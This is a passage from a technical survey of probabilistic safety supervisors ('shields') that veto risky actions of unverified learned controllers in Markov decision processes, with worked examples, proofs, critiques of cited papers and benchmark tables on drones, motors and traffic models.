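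The safety check has to cover every way of combining the permitted policies, including combinations that no past run contains, and not just the controller in the log. A supervisor decides after each history separately, so if it permits two policies, it also permits a controller that follows one of them after a coin lands heads and the other after it lands tails.

Let $W(h)$ be the highest risk that the list allows from history $h$, which ends in state $x$. Then

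$$W(h) = \max\Big\{\, V(x),\;\; \max_{a \text{ listed after } h}\; \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\, W(h\,a\,y) \Big\},$$

where $h\,a\,y$ is the history $h$ extended by action $a$ and next state $y$. As in the optimistic shield, $V$ has no step count. The formula resembles the recursion for minimal risk, but it takes the most dangerous of the listed actions instead of the safest of all actions. If no action is listed after $h$, the supervisor permits only the safest ones, and $W(h)$ is simply $V(x)$. Each use of the formula moves to a longer history, and the list is finite, so the calculation always ends.

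The supervisor has strong safety exactly when $W(x_0) \le \rho$. If $W(x_0)$ is higher, a controller that always takes the most dangerous listed action would never be vetoed and would exceed the threshold. Otherwise, no controller can do worse than $W(x_0)$, even if it differs from the one in the log. Engineers can therefore use a log from an old version of a neural network, a simulator or a different controller. A poor match between the log and the current controller leads to more vetoes but does not weaken the guarantee.

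The two-step road, with a threshold of 0.20, shows how the list uses the history. Suppose the log contains three pairs in this order: the risky action at the start, the risky action on the dry road after a risky start, and the risky action on the dry road after the fallback drove first. With the first pair, $W$ at the start is 0.19, so the pair stays. The second would raise $W$ to 0.235, so the construction discards it. The third has a risk of only 0.10 from the start. It stays too, because a run can begin with only one action, which makes the worst case the larger of 0.19 and 0.10 rather than their sum. The finished list permits the risky action on the dry road only if the car got there safely under the fallback's action.

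A controller that randomises submits a set of probabilities, which is paired with the history. The probabilities might differ slightly between runs and never exactly match an entry in the list. Heck and colleagues therefore also permit every mixture of the choices listed after the same history. This is safe because the risk of a mixture is an average of risks that the check has already covered.

The earlier *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Lin, 2017) works in the opposite direction, starting with a supervisor that permits everything. A verification program searches for a policy that exceeds the threshold. If it finds one, the method forbids the most probable path into the unsafe set that the safest policy would not also produce, and the program searches again. A learning algorithm condenses the forbidden paths into a finite automaton,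 which records only as much of the history as it needs. The supervisor is unsafe until the search ends, whereas Heck and colleagues' list is safe after every addition and can be used at any time.

### The order of the log

On the coin flip, the log might contain the fatal action after heads, followed by the fatal action after tails.

| Step | W after heads | W after tails | W at the start | Decision |
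|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the safest actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Add the fatal action after heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Keep |
| Add the fatal action after tails | 1 | 1 | 1 | Discard |

If the log contains the same two pairs in reverse order, the final list includes the fatal action after tails but not after heads. Both lists are saturated, and neither is better in general.

In other systems, the order affects how useful the list is. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and each run starts by randomly selecting one of four equally likely states. In one state the controller proposes a fatal action, and in each of the other three it proposes an action with a risk of 0.3. If the fatal action comes first in the log, it adds $0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$ to the total risk, which reaches the threshold and leaves no room for the other actions. If the three milder actions come first, they add $3 \times 0.25 \times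 0.3 = 0.225$ together, and the construction discards the fatal one. The supervisor then accepts the controller's proposal in three quarters of all runs instead of one quarter.

Heck and colleagues suggest screening the log with another shield, so that less useful choices do not take up room early on. In the example, a screen that removed every action with a risk above 0.5 would give the better list in any order.

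A discarded pair never becomes acceptable later, because each addition to the list can only raise the worst case. For every pair in the log, the finished list therefore makes the same decision as some saturated supervisor. After histories that are missing from the log, it permits only the safest actions. With more data, the list approaches a saturated supervisor, though it may never reach one in finite time.

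### Learning between runs

The list can also be built online, without an existing log. The supervisor starts by permitting only the safest actions and records every proposal during a run, including those it vetoes. After the run, it applies the same check to the new pairs and uses the enlarged list in the next run. Because the list is safe at the start of each run and does not change during the run, the probability of failure is at most $\rho$ in every run, including the first.

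The supervisor has to veto each unfamiliar risky action once before it can accept it. After a veto the fallback acts, so the run leaves the path the controller intended. Suppose the controller wants to take five risky actions in a row, and all five would fit the threshold. The first run can add only the first action to the list. The supervisor can add the second only after another run in which it accepts the first and the system happens to reach the same state again. Learning the whole sequence takes at least five runs, and usually many more if the system is highly random.

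Heck and colleagues prove in their Lemma 11 that a supervisor that avoids these vetoes by updating its list immediately may be unsafe, even though every list it uses is safe. Such a supervisor runs the check as soon as the controller proposes a new action and accepts the action if it fits.

In the coin flip example, the list contains only the safest actions at the start of the first run. If the coin lands heads, the supervisor checks the fatal action after heads, finds a worst case of 0.5 and accepts it. If the coin lands tails, it checks the fatal action after tails. The fatal action after heads is not on the list, because that branch did not occur, so the worst case is again 0.5 and the supervisor accepts. The first run therefore ends in the unsafe set whichever way the coin lands.

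The check assumes the list is the same on every branch. Here the coin flip determines which list the supervisor builds, so each branch has a list that assumes safe behaviour on the other branch. Assigning allowances after the next state is known fails for the same reason.

In this example, the damage is limited to the first run. After that, the list contains one of the fatal actions and has no room for the other, so the probability of failure falls to 0.5. With more branches, the damage lasts longer. Suppose chance selects one of 1,000 equally likely states, the controller proposes a fatal action in each, and the threshold is 0.01. Each fatal action adds 0.001 to the worst-case probability of failure, so ten of them fit on the list. A supervisor that updated the list immediately would accept the fatal action in every run until ten different states had come up, so at least the first ten runs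 would fail. If it updated the list between runs instead, the first run would be safe and no later run would fail with a probability above 0.01.

### Lists without a history

Histories rarely repeat exactly in a long run, so a list that depends on them needs a lot of data. Heck and colleagues therefore also build a *memoryless* version, whose entries pair an action with only the current state. The controller may take a listed action in that state however it got there. This list grows faster and takes less storage, but each addition is harder to check. Because a run can return to the same state many times, the worst case no longer comes from a finite tree of histories, and the construction has to analyse the whole model again.

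A memoryless list is still safe, since the check covers every controller that follows it, but it is less permissive. If two risky actions exceed the threshold only in combination, the list has to exclude one of them altogether, as in the three-state example. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) note in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* that finite memory could resolve such conflicts in theory. They also consider listing every minimal combination of actions that exceeds the threshold, but the number of such combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states.

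Engineers can also search for the best memoryless list instead of following the order of a log. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) assigns a penalty for forbidding each action and looks for the safe list with the lowest total penalty. The penalties can reflect how much an engineer values each action, and one variant also accounts for how often the system would reach the relevant states. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard, using the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Building the list from a log avoids this search because it takes actions in the order they were logged and keeps each one that fits.

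The search is still practical for some large models. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, use integer programming to maximise the number of permitted state-action pairs in models that give each probability only as a range. With the faster of two formulations, an obstacle course with 113,036 states took 3.2 seconds, while a vehicle-navigation model with 567 states took almost 43 minutes. The obstacle course has barely more state-action pairs than states, so it offers few choices, whereas the vehicle model has nearly three pairs per state. In states with a choice, the lists permitted between 67 and more than 99.9 percent of the available actions. Several lists can tie for the maximum. The basic count also treats an action the controller needs in every run the same as an action in a state it never visits, though Huynh and colleagues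 mention that weights could correct this.

A supervisor could use only the last few steps of the history, rather than all or none of it. Heck and colleagues sketch such a *sliding-window* shield and adapt the safety check to it, but leave its evaluation to future work.

### Failures and accepted actions in the tests

Heck and colleagues tested their supervisors on four models: the slippery corridor, the power-management system and two drone deliveries. The drones fly on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells, with fixed obstacles and a zone where they can collide with other drones. Each model has three controllers. The greedy one pursues reward without regard for safety, the timid one learned from rewards that favour safe choices, and the random one picks each available action with equal probability. Each model and controller pair was tested with three thresholds, for a total of 36 combinations.

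In all four models, the safest policy avoids the unsafe set completely, so the classical shield has a failure probability of zero. The offline lists came from a million steps of the controller under test. Each table cell gives the failure probability followed by the acceptance rate.

| Model, controller and threshold | Without supervisor | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online list | Offline list | Memoryless list |
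|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.4% | 0.100; 20.2% | 0; 2.0% |
| Corridor, greedy, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 93.6% | 0.125; 96.8% | 0.125; 73.5% |
| Power, greedy, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; about 100% | 0.047; 83.9% | 0.050; 84.8% | 0.044; 84.4% |
| Small drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; about 100% | 0.160; 53.8% | 0.200; 65.6% | 0.054; 23.9% |
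| Small drone grid, timid, 0.2 | 0.014 | 0; 55.4% | 0.014; about 100% | 0.009; 81.0% | 0.011; 85.5% | 0.001; 64.0% |
| Small drone grid, random, 0.2 | 0.962 | 0; 72.2% | 0.052; 83.9% | 0; 72.2% | 0; 72.2% | 0.027; 81.2% |
| Large drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% | 0.200; 74.3% | 0; 16.0% |

All three kinds of list stayed within the threshold in all 36 combinations, as the theory requires, while the additive δ-shield exceeded it in 12 of them. With the greedy power-management controller, the δ-shield left the probability of failure at 0.479. The online list reduced it to 0.047 at a threshold of 0.05 and still accepted 83.9 percent of the actions.

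However, these two numbers are not directly comparable. Heck and colleagues calculated the 0.479 from the model with no time limit, but they estimated the 0.047 from simulated runs of 50 steps because the online list keeps changing. With the optimistic shield, which accepted almost all of this controller's actions, about 16 percent of simulated runs of the same length failed. The online list therefore reduced failures within 50 steps by a factor of roughly three, rather than ten. The offline list's 0.050 was calculated in a similar way to the 0.479, but the list's log contains only runs of 50 steps. After step 50, the list permits only the safest actions, which helps keep its total risk low.

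The offline list's gains over the classical shield often grew with the threshold. The largest gain was for the timid controller in the corridor, where the list raised the acceptance rate from 2.0 to 99.7 percent at a threshold of 0.2. On the large drone grid, it raised the greedy controller's acceptance rate from 16.0 to 74.3 percent at the same threshold. The rate rose only to 25.6 percent at 0.05, and the list made no difference at 0.01. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the offline list accepted no more than the classical shield.

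Sometimes the threshold prevents any improvement. In the corridor with a threshold of 0.05, every supervisor, including the optimistic shield, accepted 2.0 percent of the greedy controller's actions. The optimistic shield permits every action that any safe supervisor could permit, so no safe list could accept more of this controller's actions.

In other cases, the log is the limiting factor. The random controller on the small drone grid produces so many different paths that a million logged steps rarely cover the history of a new run, and the offline list gained nothing at any threshold. The memoryless list raised the acceptance rate from 72.2 to 81.2 percent at a threshold of 0.2, because it requires only that the current state appear in the log. The timid controller on the same grid fails with probability 0.014 on its own, so it needs no supervision at a threshold of 0.2, yet the offline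 list vetoed 14.5 percent of its actions.

Memory made the biggest difference for the greedy controllers on the drone grids. At a threshold of 0.2, the memoryless list accepted 23.9 percent of actions on the small grid and 16.0 percent on the large one, while the offline list accepted 65.6 and 74.3 percent. For power management, the memoryless list was never more than 0.4 percentage points behind the offline list and was sometimes well ahead. With the random controller and a threshold of 0.2, for example, it accepted practically every action, compared with 84.1 percent for the offline list.

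The additive δ-shield was sometimes more permissive than any of the lists and still met the threshold, as with the greedy controller on the large drone grid. But the shield does not guarantee that the threshold will be met, and with the same controller on the small grid, it exceeded the same threshold.

The pessimistic shield's acceptance rate never differed from the classical shield's by more than 0.4 percentage points. The optimistic shield accepted nearly everything in most tests. With the random controller on the large drone grid, it failed in about 78 percent of simulated runs at every threshold, including 0.01.

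### Speed, memory and the amount of data

A supervisor with a list does more work at each step than one that only looks up minimal risks. For controllers that randomise, it solves a small linear program to check whether the submitted probabilities are a mixture of permitted ones. The online version also spends time on updates. The following speeds are for the greedy controller at a threshold of 0.2 on a single processor core, and include the time spent simulating the system.

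| Model | States | Classical, checks per second | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| Power management | 797 | 2,900 | 1,600 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 2,700 | 700 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Large drone grid | about 87,000 | 2,200 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,600 |

Even the slowest entry in the table corresponds to about 1.5 milliseconds per check, which is fast enough for many physical systems. The speed depends more on the length of a run than on the size of the model. On the small drone grid, the online version made 2,200 checks per second in runs of 10 steps and 300 in runs of 200 steps. The online version gets faster over time because it vetoes fewer actions and so has fewer pairs to add. On the same grid, the average rose from 500 checks per second over the first 63,000 steps to 800 over two million.

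The lists also use more memory. The online list for the small drone grid needed 432 megabytes, the most in any test, while the classical shield needed 1.7 megabytes. For power management, leaving out the history cut memory use from 391 megabytes to 27.

In most tests at a threshold of 0.2, the offline list came close to its final acceptance rate after 40,000 logged steps, or about 800 runs of 50 steps. The greedy controller on the small drone grid needed more steps.

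## Continuous systems and safety requirements with memory

All the rules so far rely on a finite model, but speeds, temperatures and distances vary continuously. A supervisor for a physical system therefore also needs a bound on how far the system can deviate from its finite model. Many safety requirements also depend on what happened earlier in the run, so a fixed unsafe set cannot express them. The later Safe-visor papers address both problems.

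### Gridding

Engineers turn a grid of cells into a finite model by choosing one representative point per cell and dividing the inputs into cells. They then use the system's equations to compute, for each cell and input, the probability of moving from the representative point into every other cell. One extra state represents everything outside the grid.

The real system is almost never exactly at a representative point. In the heated room, the cells are 0.001 °C wide, so the temperature can be 0.0005 °C from the centre of its cell. With noise of 0.2 °C per step, this difference can change the probability of an event at the next step by up to about 0.1 percentage points. Over 40 steps, such errors could add up to 4 percentage points, which is four times the 1 percent threshold. The actual error is probably much smaller, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but the 2019 guarantee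 does not bound it.

### Running the model alongside the system

Zhong and colleagues (2021) bound the error with an *(ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation*, adopted from earlier work on stochastic systems. The supervisor runs the finite model in parallel with the real system and keeps their outputs close. The outputs are the quantities that the safety requirement is about, such as the distance between two cars.

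Formally, the relation is a set of pairs $(x, \hat x)$ of a system state and a model state. It has to meet three conditions:

- In every pair, the two outputs differ by at most ε.
- For every pair and every model input, some input to the real system keeps the next pair in the relation with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The two starting states form a pair in the relation.

The fallback controller chooses an input $\hat a$ for the model, and an *interface function* translates it into an input for the real system. In simple cases this function is $a = \hat a + K(x - \hat x)$, with a matrix $K$ that makes the second term pull the system back towards the model. If the real car falls behind the modelled one, the correction makes the real car accelerate.

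Even with unbounded Gaussian noise, δ can be zero. After each step, the supervisor measures the new state and updates the model's state as if the same noise had acted on it. The noise then cancels in the difference between the two states, leaving only the grid's bounded rounding error.

### How ε and δ raise the minimal risk

The supervisor now computes minimal risk for the model, with a margin for the difference between model and system. A model state counts as unsafe if any output within ε of its own output would be unsafe. At each step, the recursion also assumes that losing the relation leads to failure:

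$$V_{n+1}(\hat x) = \min_{\hat a}\Big[\delta + (1-\delta)\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid \hat x,\hat a)\,V_n(\hat y)\Big].$$

The result is an upper bound on the real system's risk under the fallback.

After $n$ steps this bound is at least $1-(1-\delta)^n$, so it grows with the horizon even if the model can never fail. With δ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.1, the horizon can be at most ten steps. For 21,000 steps and a threshold of 0.001, δ can be at most about one in 21 million. In practice, a long horizon therefore requires a relation with δ = 0.

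The drawback of a larger ε is that it shrinks the region that counts as safe in the model. For example, if a distance has to stay between 0 and 3 and ε is 0.8, the distance in the model has to stay between 0.8 and 2.2.

### Requirements that depend on the past

One of the 2021 case studies is a DC motor whose speed must stay between 1.5π and 2.5π radians per second. Once the speed has reached an inner band, from 1.875π to 2.125π, it must stay between 1.75π and 2.25π for the rest of the run. A speed of 1.6π is therefore allowed only until the motor reaches the inner band. (The paper's text gives the inner band's upper end as 2.215π, but the formal definition has 2.125π, which makes the band symmetric around 2π.) The motor's current must also stay between 0 and 2.4 throughout the run.

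Zhong and colleagues express such rules with a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with a finite number of modes. At each step it reads a label for the region the output is in and moves to the next mode. The motor's automaton has one mode for the wide band, one for the narrow band and one for a violation. It starts in the wide mode, switches to the narrow mode once the speed is in the inner band, and never switches back.

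The supervisor then treats each combination of a cell and a mode as one state. The unsafe set consists of all combinations with the violation mode, so the requirement is again to avoid a fixed set. The table of minimal risks needs an entry for every combination, so its size grows in proportion to the number of modes. If the model's output is so close to the edge of a region that the real output might have a different label, the recursion uses the mode with the higher risk.

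The automaton does not track how much risk a run has taken, so the supervisor still has to record that separately.

### The two checks on each action

When the unverified controller proposes an action, the supervisor first searches for a model input that would keep the system and model in the relation with probability at least 1 − δ. If no such input exists, the supervisor vetoes the action without estimating its risk, because the table would no longer apply to the real system.

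For a linear system in which the noise cancels, this check is a single inequality:

$$\big\|A(x-\hat x) + B(a-\hat a)\big\|_M \;\le\; \varepsilon - \gamma.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state and the input affect the next state, and $M$ defines the distance that the relation uses. Engineers compute the number γ in advance as an allowance for rounding errors. The supervisor tries the model inputs one by one, and there are usually few of them.

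If at least one model input passes, the supervisor estimates the probability of a violation. This estimate extends the product rule of 2019. Let $\hat s_k$ be the model's probability that step $k$ leads to a cell where no output within ε would be a violation. The supervisor computes

$$\hat S_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\delta)\,\hat s_k, \qquad \hat R_t = (1-\delta)\Big(1-\sum_{\hat y}P(\hat y\mid \hat x_t,\hat a)\,V_{H-t-1}(\hat y)\Big),$$

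where the $V$ values also depend on the automaton's mode. It accepts the action if the estimated violation probability, $1-\hat S_t\hat R_t$, is at most ρ. If several model inputs passed the first check, it uses the one with the highest estimated risk.

### What the theorem leaves open

Zhong and colleagues state that this supervisor keeps the probability of a violation at or below the threshold. Their proof uses the same disputed step as the proof for the product rule. Their theorem also doesn't require the minimal risk to stay below a limit in every safe state. If engineers add such a limit for every safe combination of cell and mode, the proof of the weaker guarantee, $2\rho-\rho^2$, also applies to this supervisor. A risk budget whose deductions come from the same table would need this limit only at the start.

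The problem is worse for requirements that something must happen by a deadline. For these, the paper uses another estimate, whose history factor is the probability that the run has not yet fulfilled the requirement, rather than the probability that it has not yet violated it.

In the three-state example, suppose a run fulfils its requirement by getting through all three states, and the threshold is 0.2. No run can succeed before the end, so the history factor stays at 1. The supervisor estimates a risk of 0.19 for the risky action in each of the first two states. It accepts both actions, and the run fails with probability 0.271. The original product rule would have vetoed the second action.

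Limiting the minimal risk cannot fix this version, because runs that have already failed also count as "not yet fulfilled". Engineers can avoid the problem by treating a missed deadline as a violation. The automaton then has to count steps, but the supervisor can use the estimate for avoiding violations.

### Two simulated systems

The 2021 paper tests both kinds of requirement, with 100,000 simulated runs each. In the first study, one car follows another whose speed varies at random. The distance between them must always stay between 0 and 10. It must also reach the range from 0 to 3 within eight steps and then stay there for three steps. The unverified controller picks its inputs at random.

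In the motor study, the unverified controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to follow a target speed. A run lasts seven minutes, or 21,000 steps of 0.02 seconds. The results also appear in Zhong's dissertation.

| | Two cars | DC motor |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| δ | 0.01 | 0 |
| ε | 0.80 | 0.114 |
| Satisfactory runs with the supervisor | 100% | 100% |
| Satisfactory runs with the fallback alone | 100% | 100% |
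| Satisfactory runs with the unverified controller alone | 55.87% | 0% |
| Acceptance rate | 27.27% | 84.73% |
| Average time per check | 0.10 ms | 0.38 ms |

If none of the 100,000 runs failed, the failure probability is below about 0.003 percent with 95 percent confidence. The two-car threshold would have allowed 10 percent. The supervisor was therefore much stricter than required, and it may have vetoed many actions unnecessarily.

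In the motor study, much of the vetoing probably took place between steps 10,000 and 12,500, when the target speed was 1.78π instead of the 2.1π used for most of the run. The narrow band applied by then, and the target was only 0.094 radians per second above the band's lower limit, which is less than ε. This phase covers 12 percent of the run, and the supervisor vetoed 15 percent of all actions.

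The motor is also an easy test for the disputed theorem. According to the printed equations, a suitable voltage can move the speed in one step from anywhere in the permitted band to a point dozens of noise standard deviations from either limit. The fallback's risk is therefore practically zero from every safe state, and in that case the theorem's conclusion holds despite the error in its proof.

### Finer grids and smaller models

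Zhong and colleagues repeated the motor study with six grids, using 10,000 runs for each. The memory figures below are not from the paper. They are based on 40 inputs and eight bytes for each combination of current state, input and next state.

| Cells | States | ε | Time per check | Memory for the transition table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 0.502 | 0.24 ms | 3 MB |
| 20 × 20 | 401 | 0.230 | 0.26 ms | 51 MB |
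| 30 × 30 | 901 | 0.152 | 0.32 ms | 260 MB |
| 40 × 40 | 1,601 | 0.114 | 0.38 ms | 820 MB |
| 50 × 50 | 2,501 | 0.091 | 0.44 ms | 2.0 GB |
| 60 × 60 | 3,601 | 0.076 | 0.50 ms | 4.1 GB |

A finer grid reduces ε and so lowers the bound on the fallback's risk. With the coarsest grid, ε is almost two thirds of the narrow band's half-width. Checking takes only twice as long with the finest grid as with the coarsest, and even half a millisecond is short compared with the motor's 20-millisecond step. Memory is the tighter constraint, because memory use grows with the square of the number of states.

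The transition table grows even faster with the number of quantities in the state. The two-car system has three quantities, the distance and the two speeds. With 100 cells for each, the grid has a million states, and the full table would need about 149,000 GB. Zhong and colleagues therefore first replaced the system with a simplified model with only one quantity. Its grid has 101 states, and its table needs 1.55 MB.

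The comparison somewhat overstates the difference because it counts every pair of states. In the full model, most next states are almost impossible to reach from a given cell. A table without them would need a few gigabytes by a rough count, but the supervisor would have to add the omitted probabilities to the risk.

The noise affects the simplified model differently from the real system, so it no longer cancels completely. This is why the two-car study has a δ above zero, and it is part of the reason its ε is so large.

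### Disturbances without known probabilities

Some influences on a system are not random noise. A drone that follows a ground vehicle has to cope with the driver's decisions, for which engineers may have no probabilities. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, treat such an influence as an opponent that chooses its move $w$ after seeing the controller's action. The recursion then takes the opponent's worst move for each of the controller's inputs:

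$$V_{n+1}(\hat x) = \min_{\hat a}\max_{\hat w}\Big[\delta + (1-\delta)\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid \hat x,\hat a,\hat w)\,V_n(\hat y)\Big].$$

The acceptance rule also assumes the worst move at every step, even for past steps, where the supervisor has a record of what the vehicle did. A cautious driver therefore does not make the supervisor more permissive.

The theorem states that the violation probability stays within the threshold whatever the opponent does. Its proof again relies on the disputed step. Zhong and colleagues remark that a threshold is achievable if the fallback can meet it from the starting states, but this condition is not enough for their rule. In the delayed-crash example, the fallback has no risk at the start, yet the violation probability under the rule far exceeds the threshold. Adding an opponent with only one possible move turns that example into a game of this kind.

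*Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem for the same supervisor in terms of the probability of staying safe. Its proof sketch relies on the inequality at steps where the supervisor accepts an action, but does not cover steps where the fallback acts.

### The quadrotor

Both papers apply the method to a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has to stay above a moving ground vehicle. Separate supervisors control the east–west and north–south directions. In each direction, the quadrotor must stay within 0.5 metres of the vehicle for one minute, or 600 steps. The north–south requirement also has memory. If the quadrotor comes within 0.3 metres of the vehicle in that direction, its offset may be at most 0.4 metres one step later and 0.45 metres two steps later.

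The threshold is 0.01 in each direction, so the probability of a violation in at least one direction could be up to 0.02. The grid covers offset and relative speed with 2,001 states, and the model has 25 inputs for the quadrotor and 12 for the vehicle. Computing the tables took 1.2 hours for the east–west direction and 5.2 hours for the north–south direction, which has the larger automaton.

The quadrotor can accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared and the vehicle at up to 0.6. The correction that keeps the quadrotor close to the model can use about 1.3 of the 2.5, which limits the model's own input to about 1.2. The papers print this limit as 0.12, probably by mistake. At 0.12, the modelled quadrotor could not keep up with the vehicle, and no useful guarantee would be possible.

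The 2022 simulation used random inputs for both the quadrotor and the vehicle. The 2023 simulation used a neural network trained to follow the vehicle, which drove along a clover-shaped path. The same type of network also controlled a real quadrotor in a laboratory with a motion-capture system.

| | Simulation, random inputs | Simulation, trained network | Real quadrotor, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
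| Simulated runs | 100,000 | 10,000 | |
| Acceptance rate, east–west | 70.51% | 92.75% | 2.50% |
| Acceptance rate, north–south | 70.03% | 92.40% | 8.00% |
| Safe runs with the supervisor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safe runs without it | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average time per check | 2.4 ms | 3.1–3.3 ms | 3.4–4.2 ms |

The checks fit easily into the 100 milliseconds between steps. In simulation, the trained network never violated the requirements on its own, but the supervisor still vetoed more than 7 percent of its actions. Zhong and colleagues attribute these vetoes to the assumption that the vehicle will behave in the worst possible way.

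The fallback flew the real quadrotor almost all of the time. The network performed worse there than in simulation, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to differences between the training model and the physical system. The acceptance rule may also have kept the fallback in control, because no further action can pass once the product of past survival probabilities is below 0.99. The papers do not separate vetoes by cause or report how many flights the 100 and 0 percent figures are based on.

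None of these tests includes a hostile vehicle. Zhong and colleagues say that a hostile strategy for the vehicle is difficult to design. But the recursion already finds the vehicle's worst move against the fallback for every cell of the model, so a simulation could at least have used those moves.

The quadrotor is also a harder case for the theorem than the motor. Suppose it is 0.42 metres from the vehicle and drifting outwards at 0.38 metres per second. It is still within the limit, but with ε = 0.067 the model's limit is about 0.433 metres, and the quadrotor will almost certainly cross that on the next step, whatever the fallback does. The minimal risk in this state is therefore close to 1, and even the weaker guarantee does not apply unless engineers add such states to the unsafe set.

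As in the delayed-crash example, the product may hardly fall after an action that could have led to such a state. A controller designed to exploit this might be able to take a risk of almost 1 percent many times in 600 steps. Random inputs and a network trained to follow the vehicle are unlikely to do so.

### Supervisors that use only the current state

Zhong's dissertation also develops supervisors that need no history. They use a *controlled invariant set*, a region in which some controller can keep the system despite any disturbance of bounded size. This set plays the same role as the recovery region in Simplex. The guarantee is not probabilistic and has no time limit, but it requires bounded disturbances, so it does not cover Gaussian noise.

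Zhong computes these sets for linear systems without a grid. One version handles requirements on infinitely long runs, such as returning to a region again and again. It combines the system's state with the mode of an automaton, which records the part of the history that the requirement depends on. The calculation refines the set in rounds and approaches the largest possible one, but it may never finish, so Zhong also provides two approximations that stop after a finite number of rounds. Zhong applies the method to a truck's cruise control and a quadrotor.

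Another version computes the set directly from measured data when the system's equations are unknown, but it covers only the requirement to stay within a fixed safe region. Its examples are an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter. Zhong's publication list includes a 2023 manuscript with Jahanshahi and Zamani on supervising controllers when sensors measure only part of the state.

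## When the model of the system is estimated or wrong

The acceptance rules require no knowledge of the controller, but they all take the probability of each next state from a model. Engineers usually estimate at least some of these probabilities from data. The guarantee then holds for the estimated model, but the real system may fail more often.

### How far a wrong model can shift the risk

Suppose that, for every state and action, the model and the real system differ by at most $e$ in the probability of any event at the next step. The largest such difference is the *total variation distance*.

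Now run the model and the real system side by side from the same state, with the same controller and supervisor. Because their probabilities are so close, it is possible to draw the two next states jointly so that they agree with probability at least $1-e$. While the two runs agree, the supervisor has the same history in both and makes the same decision, so the argument repeats at the next step. With probability at least $(1-e)^H$ the runs agree for all $H$ steps, and then either both fail or neither does. Therefore

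$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(\text{failure})\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\le\; H e.$$

A real system exactly reaches the middle expression if the model contains no risk and the system fails with probability $e$ at every step.

In the heated room, with 40 steps and a threshold of 1 percent, an error of one in 4,000 per step could raise the risk to twice the permitted level. For the traffic light, with 8,186 steps and a threshold of 0.05 percent, an error of one in 16 million per step could do the same. The error from gridding a known model also adds up over the steps.

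Estimating probabilities this precisely takes a lot of data. If an event never occurs in 12,000 samples, its probability is below one in 4,000 with 95 percent confidence. For a probability near one half, the same precision takes about 15 million samples. The room model has 50,000 combinations of cell and heater setting, and engineers would have to sample each one separately unless they had further knowledge.

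The bound is often too pessimistic, because an error matters only if it moves probability between states with different minimal risks. On the two-step road, suppose the ice causes a crash with probability 0.25 instead of the modelled 0.20. Then $e$ is 0.05, so the bound allows a shift of 0.10. Under the budget rule, the real probability of a crash is $0.10 + 0.45 \times 0.25 = 0.2125$, which is only 0.0225 above the model's figure but still exceeds the threshold of 0.20.

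A supervisor can allow for the error by setting aside $H e$ from its risk budget at the start. The earlier proof then still holds, because each step raises the expected minimal risk by at most $e$ more than the charge. In the heated room, the fallback leaves a budget of only about 0.18 percentage points, so an error of one in 22,000 per step would use it up.

### Interval models

Setting aside the same amount at every step ignores the fact that engineers know some probabilities much better than others. An *interval model* instead gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. It is a common kind of *robust MDP*, an MDP with a set of possible probabilities for each state and action. The supervisor calculates risk for the most dangerous probabilities in the set:

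$$V_n(x) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x,a)} \sum_y P(y)\, V_{n-1}(y).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(x,a)$ contains every distribution that respects the limits for state $x$ and action $a$. The maximum is easy to find by giving each next state its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

On the two-step road, suppose the unverified controller's first action crashes the car with probability 0.08 to 0.12 and leads to the icy and the dry road with probability 0.40 to 0.50 each. On the ice, a crash has a probability between 0.15 and 0.25. The lower limits for the first action add up to 0.88, which leaves 0.12 to assign. The crash receives 0.04 and the ice the other 0.08. The worst-case risk is therefore

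$$0.12 + 0.48 \times 0.25 = 0.24.$$

This exceeds the threshold of 0.20, so the supervisor vetoes the action. It would accept the same action with the original figures, which lie inside these ranges, and it could also accept it with narrower ranges.

The budget rule works unchanged with these tables. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the minimal risk rises on average by no more than the charge, so the threshold still holds. It holds even if the probabilities vary from step to step, as when a road surface wears down, provided they stay within their ranges.

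### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines worst-case calculation with the 2025 shield in which the controller submits an allowance for each possible next state. The method assumes that engineers can sample transitions from every state and action, for example in a simulator, but do not know the transition probabilities.

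Each transition's probability is estimated by counting how often the transition occurred and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a probability estimated from counts. All the intervals must be correct at once, so the total permitted error is divided among them. In a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95 percent, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.00005. If a transition never occurs in 10 samples, its upper limit is then 65 percent. After 20,000 samples without an occurrence, the limit is about 0.05 percent.

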